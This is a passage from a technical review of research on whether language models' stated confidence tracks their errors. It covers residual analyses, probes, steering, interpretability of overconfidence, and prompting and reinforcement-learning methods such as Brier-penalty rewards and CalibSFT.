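A gap of this kind doesn't prove that stated confidence measures anything other than the chance of being right. In the earlier example, a model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.64 for correctness. If that model abstains whenever its confidence is below 80, its confidence predicts whether it abstains perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The gap is 0.36, even though the model is using its confidence exactly as it should.

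Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, and tested what remained. For each model and question set, the steps are:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability.
2. Subtract the predicted confidence from the actual confidence. The remainder is the residual. If answers with a token probability of 0.7 typically get a confidence of 80, one that gets 90 has a residual of +10.
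3. Calculate the residual's AUROC for correctness.
4. Calculate its AUROC for the later decision.

The table gives the results for confidence stated in phrases.

| Model and questions | Correctness, before | Correctness, residual | Decision, before | Decision, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.560 | 0.502 | 0.786 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.533 | 0.410 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
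| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.587 | 0.472 | 0.707 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.557 | 0.424 | 0.653 | 0.571 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.629 | 0.575 | 0.694 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.626 | 0.402 | 0.781 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.615 | 0.505 | 0.759 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.645 | 0.525 | 0.691 | 0.633 |

Stated confidence with token probability removed has a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness and 0.64 for the decision to commit. In these models, stated confidence therefore adds almost nothing to token probability for predicting errors, but it contains other information associated with that decision. Token probability with stated confidence removed still separates right answers from wrong ones, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

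Kumaran concludes that stated confidence combines evidence about correctness with a separate readiness to commit. The argument is that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision to commit. But that holds only if the noise affects the stated score and not the decision. Suppose the evidence for an answer supports a score of 75, a random error adds 10, and the model commits to any answer that scores above 80. The model commits to this answer, but would have abstained if the error had been −10. The residual then predicts the decision even though it is random.

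The residual analysis shows that the rating and the decision share a factor that has little to do with correctness, but it doesn't identify that factor. It could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will state high confidence in that answer and also stand by it. Asking a model to commit or abstain is close to asking about its confidence again, and its two assessments of one answer can easily agree with each other more than with the facts.

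Kumaran also treats residuals with an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness as strong evidence, because lower residual confidence then goes with more right answers. The subtraction itself can cause this, because among answers with the same stated confidence, the residual is lowest where token probability is highest, and those answers are more often right. The effect is most extreme for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly all the stated numbers were 100. The residual's AUROC there was 0.215, almost exactly 1 minus the token probability's 0.79. The same artefact makes the residual worse at predicting the decision, so the results in the last column may be understated.

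### The same test on reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models on four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases, by a median AUROC difference of 0.16. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.77. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for Gemini 3 Flash on the two easier sets was small enough that it could be due to chance.

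Qwen3 235B was tested with and without reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning raised its accuracy from 43% to 87% and the AUROC of its stated confidence phrases for correctness from 0.645 to 0.692. The gap between how well the phrases predicted the model's decision and how well they predicted correctness also grew, from 0.05 to 0.18. One likely reason is that the later requests for a confidence rating and a decision both included the model's reasoning, so a persuasive mistake in that reasoning can raise the rating and also lead the model to commit.

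The residual analysis is weaker for these models because token probability measures the evidence poorly once a model has reasoned its way to an option. Still, after Kumaran removed the effects of both token probability and correctness, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the decision.

### How probes and steering work

Researchers study a model's activations to find out where its stated confidence comes from. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total predicts something they have labels for, such as whether the answer was right, and then test the probe on questions they didn't use to choose the weights.

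The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two probes with weights u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ ÷ √(Σ uᵢ² × Σ vᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two probe directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. When the directions are orthogonal, one probe's reading can change without the other's, but the readings may still be related in practice. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and a probe with weights (1, 0) read the first while a probe with weights (0, 1) read the second. Their cosine similarity would be 0, but if the two activations always rose and fell together, the probes would give matching readings on every question.

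Steering changes the activations while the model runs. A common method averages the activations from cases where the model stated high confidence, subtracts the average from cases where it stated low confidence, and adds a multiple of the resulting direction to the activations. If stated confidence then goes up, that direction can influence it. A probe can't show this, because it only reads the activations.

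### When the model works out its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model assesses its answer only when someone requests a rating, or earlier. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. At each token, the model can use only the text so far, so at the line break right after the answer, it has no information yet that a request for confidence is coming.

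Steering at this line break changed the confidence the model later stated, but steering at the next token did not. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model states its confidence. This order suggests that the model stores an assessment at the line break and retrieves it later.

Kumaran and colleagues then replaced the activations for the answer with averages, which removed the information about what the answer was. The model's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought part of the confidence back. When they copied the line-break activations from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence, stated confidence in the second question fell, although its wording and answer had not changed.

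In a further test, cutting the connections from the last token of the prompt to the question or the answer changed the stated rating about 10% of the time, no more than in a control test. Cutting its connection to the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time. This supports retrieval, but about four-fifths of the ratings stayed the same, so the line break can't be the only route, though Kumaran and colleagues regard it as the main one.

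The model stores more than token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The main pattern also appeared on mathematics questions, in a smaller Qwen model, and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

#### What the stored assessment predicts

In the abstention study, Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 at the equivalent position, straight after its SimpleQA answers. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01). At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information appeared with the answer.

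The answers formed two clusters when projected onto the first probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 abstained. Whether the model would abstain was therefore largely predictable before it was given the choice. Steering gave some evidence that confidence also affects abstention. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and steered the model towards low confidence, which made Gemma 4 abstain more often.

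In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected an answer, that answer was wrong about five times in six.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which of the model's wrong answers it would reject. A probe at the line break did this with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probability. Because every answer in the comparison was wrong, these scores measure how well rejection was predicted, not how well errors were detected. The activations contained far more information about the model's coming verdict than its stated confidence did. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the probe also weakly predicted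 whether the new answer would be right (0.614), while the model's outputs did not (0.475).

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but fail to report it. They had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with that share at 0.80. On test questions, a probe of this kind explained at most 55% of the variation in accuracy, and another probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the weights of these two probes was below 0.04 in every layer.

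The accuracy probe is good evidence that activations help predict which questions a model will get right. The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence that stated confidence doesn't depend on this information. In an activation space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to orthogonal, and many different sets of probe weights can predict the same thing nearly equally well. Correlating the two probes' predictions across questions would be a more direct test.

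Miao and Ungar also compared directions calculated from averages, such as the difference between the averages for high-confidence and low-confidence cases. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and conclude that solving a problem disrupts the model's confidence.

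The name is stronger than the experiment supports. Miao and Ungar took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, so the change must come from the instruction to do both tasks, not from the reasoning. An opposed direction also doesn't prove that stated confidence was lower on right answers, for the same reason that orthogonal directions don't prove it was unrelated to correctness. The result comes from a small model without chat training, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that reasoning models often discriminate better between right and wrong answers.

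Steering showed that the confidence direction controls how high the stated confidence is, but not that it affects how well that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. On mathematics questions, steering moved Qwen's average stated confidence between 29% and 93%, and Mistral's between 23% and 99%.

### What pushes the number up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter chat models had answered wrongly, replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, and measured how this changed the model's preference for high confidence scores over low ones. They focused on cases where the preference dropped sharply, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

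They then estimated which connections between the model's components accounted for the difference. Fewer than 1% of the connections reproduced more than 85% of it, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high scores. The components involved were mainly in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same across all three question sets. These components responded to whichever answer the model had given, mostly regardless of whether it was right.

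Steering ten components reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. This is strong evidence that the components affect how high the confidence scores are, but not that they affect how well the scores distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

#### Whose answer it is

Labeling an answer as the model's own can also inflate the model's confidence in it. Chat models receive text marked as coming from either the user or the assistant (the model itself). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open models rated the four options of MMLU questions, with each option shown once as the assistant's answer and once as the user's.

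On average, confidence was 18.1 points higher for the assistant's answers when models gave a percentage and 26.8 points higher when they chose a phrase. P(True), the probability of the token "True", was 15.8 points higher. The effect varied greatly between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

Three of the four options were wrong, and the models would not have chosen most of them, so the effect comes from the label and not from any work the model did to reach the answer. The effect also does not depend on whether the answer is right. If it raised every score equally, discrimination would stay the same, but on a scale that stops at 100, a large increase pushes many scores to the limit and the differences between them disappear.

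#### Words that express doubt while the number does not

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short logic stories to compare ways of expressing uncertainty. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and not in the white one, so the blue box is possible but not certain. They gave Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched off, 300 stories that left the answer open like this.

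| Way of answering | Unwarranted certainty | Errors corrected by boosting uncertainty features |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence ("is" or "might be") | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Answering or choosing "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Confidence score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The model wrote a suitably cautious sentence for most of the stories, but gave most of them the highest confidence score, 5. To find out why, Mazzaccara and colleagues broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to something specific. They found that certainty was the model's default, and that a small group of features could override it by making words such as "might" and "could" more likely. Roughly tripling the activity of the 20 strongest of these features corrected nearly all the wording errors but almost none of the scoring errors. Where the score was wrong, the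 model gave a 5 an average probability of 0.95 before the boost, and the boost barely reduced it.

Mazzaccara and colleagues chose the features for their effect on wording, so it isn't surprising that wording changed most. The request for a score was also ambiguous. When asked how confident it was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, a model could reasonably give a 5 if it was certain that the story left the answer open. But the same features also affected "I don't know" answers, which suggests that they represent uncertainty more generally and that the numerical score is unusually insensitive to it.

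### Missing information or a failure to report it

When stated confidence has almost no correlation with errors, the model may have no information about which of its answers are wrong, or it may have that information but not use it when it states a number. Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 suggest that both happen, on different questions.

On MMLU-Pro, the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80, but its stated numbers didn't reflect this information and were no better than chance. On SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.66 for both token probability and the probe. The stated numbers were again close to chance, but there was much less information for them to reflect. The AUROC was probably lower on SimpleQA because little in a model's activations marks an answer as wrong when the model misremembers an obscure fact. Lucky guesses can't explain the low figure,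 since at 58% accuracy on four options they would still allow an AUROC of about 0.88.

Most of the evidence on reasoning questions suggests that models have internal signs of uncertainty but fail to report them. Qwen3-4B's sentences about the boxes showed doubt that its scores did not reflect. On the logic arguments that Pawitan and Holmes used, GPT-4o's accuracy rose with its token probabilities, but its stated confidence was always 100. These are mostly short problems that models answered without written reasoning, though, and a mistake deep in a long proof could be more like the misremembered fact, with no internal sign that it is wrong.

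Probe results need careful interpretation because researchers train a probe using information the model doesn't have, namely which answers were right. If a model does badly on geometry, a probe can detect from its activations that a question is about geometry and learn from the labels that the model usually gets such questions wrong. This can happen even if the model contains no assessment of its own ability at geometry. Miao and Ungar read the activations before the model answered, so their probe could have worked entirely in this way. This explanation is less likely for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, where the probe for correctness was near chance until the model had answered. Researchers could check by training a probe on a different model's activations for the same questions. If it predicted the first model's errors equally well, the information would be about the questions and not about that model.

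A probe can't show that the model uses an assessment, even when one is present. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence and correctness from the activations at several tokens where steering had no effect on the stated rating. Steering tests for an effect, but it may change activations in ways that rarely occur naturally. Copying activations from one question to another is more convincing because the copied activations come from the model's normal operation. A probe that performs poorly doesn't prove that the information is missing, since it could be at another token or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

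The two explanations lead to different expectations about how much stated confidence could improve. If Gemma 4's stated numbers reflected everything in its token probabilities, their AUROC on MMLU-Pro could rise from 0.50 to at least 0.80. On SimpleQA, reporting everything the probe found would raise AUROC only from 0.51 to about 0.66.

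## Attempts to make stated confidence track errors

If a model has information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, a different prompt or further training might correct this. New prompts have made only small differences so far. Training has made much larger ones, but much of the improvement is in the average level of confidence. Discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, improves less on tasks unlike the training questions.

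### Changing the prompt

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied the confidence scale for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its responses. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better for every model, and a scale from 0 to 5 worked worse.

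Their main measure of discrimination is

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers above a cut-off) − z(share of wrong answers above it)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, meta-d′ is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. Moving from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised it from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini. If the scores followed bell curves, those gains would add only 0.01 to 0.02 to AUROC.

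A scale from 60 to 100 did clearly worse, with GPT-5.2 falling to 1.38. Part of that drop may come from the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95, which Dai and Wang applied after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. A score of 95 is above 0.9 on the usual scale, but on the 60–100 scale it converts to 35 ÷ 40 = 0.875, which is below both cut-offs.

The models also kept choosing round numbers on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 77% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

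#### Whether different formats agree

Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence on the same questions in three formats: a score from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. Before collecting the data, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between scores and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between scores and choices.

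If scores and labels reflect the same underlying confidence equally well, with independent errors, the correlation of 0.13 between them implies that each has a correlation of only about 0.35 (the square root) with that confidence. Saturation partly explains these low correlations, since 13,121 of the 15,000 scores were 90 or higher. But it can't explain why the models passed on 27% of the questions with those scores, since passing made sense only when confidence was below two-thirds.

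These models were small, and larger ones may be more consistent. But for models this small, a good result with one format is weak evidence that another would work.

#### A separate question and a list of alternatives

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, asked Llama 3.1 8B in a separate request whether its answer to a factual question was correct. They used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% fell from 89% to 40%, but expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, from 0.357 to 0.340. Confidence presumably fell on many right answers too. Rescaling the original scores lowered ECE further, to 0.185, but left 69% of the wrong answers above 50% confidence.

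Another approach is to have the model consider other answers first. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), the model lists candidate answers and then states its confidence in each one independently. Suppose it gives 90 to its own answer but also 80 and 70 to two competing ones. Only one of them can be right, so the scores should total no more than 100. Dividing by their actual total of 240 reduces the 90 to 38. If the competing answers had each received 5, the 90 would have stayed at 90. This method can therefore assign different final confidence to two answers with the same original score, which rescaling a single score can't do. Rating every alternative takes extra computation, although a smaller model may be able to write the list.

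### How preference training raises confidence

Developers train most chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then adjust the chat model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They added a random confidence score to each of a set of responses that people had already compared, once from 7 to 10 and once from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the high score, even when people had rejected the response. Leng and colleagues also compared two chat models with their versions from before preference training. On commonsense questions, both models' confidence scores were more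 concentrated at the top of the scale after the training.

The rise was small in one of these models, Llama 3 8B. Leng and colleagues tested it before and after preference training on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points. Average confidence was already at least 86% before preference training, so it had little room to rise. Llama's ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons because its accuracy rose more than its confidence, although Leng and colleagues conclude that preference training harms calibration.

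A variant of the training that used the ordinary reward model provides stronger evidence about the cause. A quarter of its single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores directly affected the confidence Llama learned to state. When Llama answered without reasoning first, its average confidence rose to about 99% or more on all six sets, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52.

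One of the remedies that Leng and colleagues propose changes the reward to

r + 2 × (r − recent average of r) × (C − 0.5)

where r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score and C is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence now raises the reward for a better-than-average answer and lowers it for a worse one. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered Llama's ECE by about 0.08 on average and left accuracy about the same. AUROC rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with almost no average change. The method made the model less overconfident on question sets it had not trained on, but no better at identifying its errors.

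### A reward for stating the true chance

Reasoning models receive further training by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems with checkable answers and the training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so the reward doesn't encourage stating 60% instead of 100%. It also doesn't encourage the model to say that it doesn't know, because that response gets 0 and a guess might get 1.

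Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With Z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

R = Z − (C − Z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − C)² = 2C − C², and a wrong one earns −C². The average reward is therefore

p(2C − C²) − (1 − p)C² = 2pC − C² = p² − (C − p)²

The last term is never positive and is zero only when C = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows what different scores earn when that chance is 60%.

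| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

When the model reports its confidence honestly, the average reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone wouldn't ensure this, because a model could avoid it completely by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, whereas honestly stating 60% confidence would bring an average penalty of 0.24.

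The same problem arises if a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty. A model that has a 60% chance of being right, and says so, then earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is less than the 0 it would earn for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with penalties that have a suitable upper limit, which the logarithmic penalty lacks.

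Better discrimination between right and wrong answers also raises the reward, but often by less than matching average confidence to overall accuracy does. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%. Always stating 100% gives an average reward of 0.20, and always stating the overall accuracy of 60% gives 0.36. Stating 90% for the first half and 30% for the second gives (0.81 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.45. Nearly two-thirds of the possible gain therefore comes from lowering every score by the same amount, which doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

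### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions. They then tested each trained model on similar questions and on five or six other benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
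|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths, usual reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Maths, Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Maths, examples then Brier penalty | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

After training on HotpotQA with the usual reward, the model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate. It must therefore have stated about 100% almost every time. The Brier penalty improved both calibration and discrimination, with little loss of accuracy on questions like those in training. (On HotpotQA, some of the discrimination may come from noticing that a paragraph is missing, which is easier than noticing a mistake in reasoning.)

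The token probabilities of the model trained with the usual reward had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than the 0.69 for stated confidence after training with the penalty. So training with the penalty may have taught the model to report information it already had.

The gains partly carried over to new tasks, where the maths-trained model's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.52 for a model trained with the usual reward. A separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to predict errors had an AUROC of 0.78 on maths but only 0.55 on the new tasks.

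The last row of the table shows a version first trained on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 assessed the uncertainty of the model's solutions. It had the best discrimination of the maths-trained versions, but its accuracy on new tasks was 8.7 points lower than that of the version trained with the usual reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that training on these examples made the model lose some of its other abilities.

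Telling the model trained with the usual reward to first analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar change in calibration in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model stayed overconfident when its reward depended only on correctness, but became well calibrated with Brier-type rewards.

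#### Factual questions and a marker for doubt

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Its expected calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, mainly because its average confidence fell from 87% to 40%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Training also improved discrimination. Before training, confidence was about 9 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones overall. After training, the gap was between 16 and 36 points on each of the five question sets, so pooling easy and hard sets can't explain the improvement. The correlation between confidence and the share of repeated attempts that were right rose from 0.18 to 0.52. All the tests used factual questions, some requiring several steps, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to mathematics or logic.

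Training the model on examples with suitable confidence scores, instead of using rewards, also reduced overconfidence. But the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 24.5% to 21.1%, whereas with the reward it rose to 27.4%.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for writing a marker in its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The share of all answers that were both wrong and marked rose from 38% to 59%, while accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, so the model marked about 46% of its errors before training and 82% afterwards. But it also marked 36% of its right answers, up from 3%. Because the marker is either present or absent, its AUROC can be calculated from these shares, and it rose only from 0.71 to 0.73. The model mostly learned to use the marker more often, which helps a user who wants to catch as many errors as possible, but it barely improved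 at distinguishing errors from right answers.

### Why it matters where the scores start

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before this training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. They argue that starting with scores this concentrated makes lower scores hard to learn.

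In a simplified version of the training, the pressure to state a particular score more often is

chance of stating the score × (average reward for that score − average reward over all scores)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states either 60% or 100%. The rewards are 0.36 and 0.20, as in the table above. If the model states each half the time, the pressure towards 60% is 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.28) = 0.04. If it states 60% only once in a hundred times, the pressure is 0.01 × (0.36 − 0.2016) = 0.0016, about 25 times weaker. Stating 60% gets the higher reward in both cases, but in the second the model rarely states it, so training rarely reinforces it.

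In Wang and colleagues' tests on maths benchmarks, training with the Brier penalty raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. Their report that discrimination failed to improve while they trained Qwen3-8B with this penalty therefore overstates the problem. Starting with concentrated confidence scores seems to slow learning but not stop it.

#### CalibSFT

Their remedy, called CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. It works in four steps:

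1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 answers that were right and the answer's own result (1 or 0).
3. The training set takes equal numbers of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to state the targets for all these answers, but learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

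For example, if 30 of the model's 50 answers to a question are right, its accuracy on that question is 0.6. The right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target still equals the model's accuracy (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6), but the different targets also train the model to distinguish between its attempts.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, then tested it on eight maths benchmarks and eight others.

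| Training | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Brier penalty alone | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier penalty | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

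On its own, CalibSFT improved discrimination on maths but made it worse on the other benchmarks, even though ECE there fell by almost half.

Reinforcement learning reversed that loss. Wang and colleagues tried five reinforcement learning methods, and all five reached a higher AUROC on both groups of benchmarks when they started from CalibSFT. The average gain was 0.066 on maths and 0.032 on the new tasks, with no loss of average accuracy. Most of the new tasks test factual recall or reading, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of reasoning.

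With the Brier penalty, CalibSFT also raised the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight maths benchmarks from 0.77 to 0.96. This correlation compares whole benchmarks, so it isn't evidence about individual errors.

The confidence format still affected results after training. AUROC on maths was 0.863 with 101 possible probabilities, 0.861 with 21, and 0.796 with the words "low", "medium" and "high". This fits Dai and Wang's finding that a 21-value scale performs as well as the usual one but a very coarse scale does not.

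### Distilling repeated attempts into one score

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can happen when training examples contain too few low confidence targets. Cacioli aimed to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence based on how often it would be right in ten attempts at the question. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence was 95% if all ten answers were right and 5% if none were.

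The preregistered plan limited training to the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed almost all the low confidence targets. After training, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rules, the experiment should have stopped there.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the questions.

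The model now stated 5% for about half of its answers and 95% for nearly all the rest. It was right on 22% of the answers at 5% and on 77% of those at 95%, a correlation of 0.55. These scores are useful for finding errors, but they are too extreme to use as probabilities, and a user can't choose a stricter or looser cut-off. The scores are probably this extreme because 85% of the training questions had either no right answers or ten. CalibSFT avoids a similar imbalance by using equal numbers of answers for each target.

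Accuracy on trivia still fell, to 49.7%. The fall was almost the same when the training set excluded wrong answers, so learning from them can't be the whole explanation.

Cacioli estimates that the new scores recover about 77% of the discrimination available from ten attempts, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But that signal is the number of correct answers among the ten, which can't be counted without the answer key. A user without the key could count only how many answers agreed, which would miss mistakes the model repeats. A fairer comparison is with a probe of the original model's activations, which reached an AUROC of up to 0.837 on the same questions.

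On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose from 54% to 77%, which is hard to attribute to better confidence. The training changed the format of the model's answers, and the control model's replies were readable for only 66 of the 498 questions. It is therefore unclear how much of either gain came from learning when to be confident.
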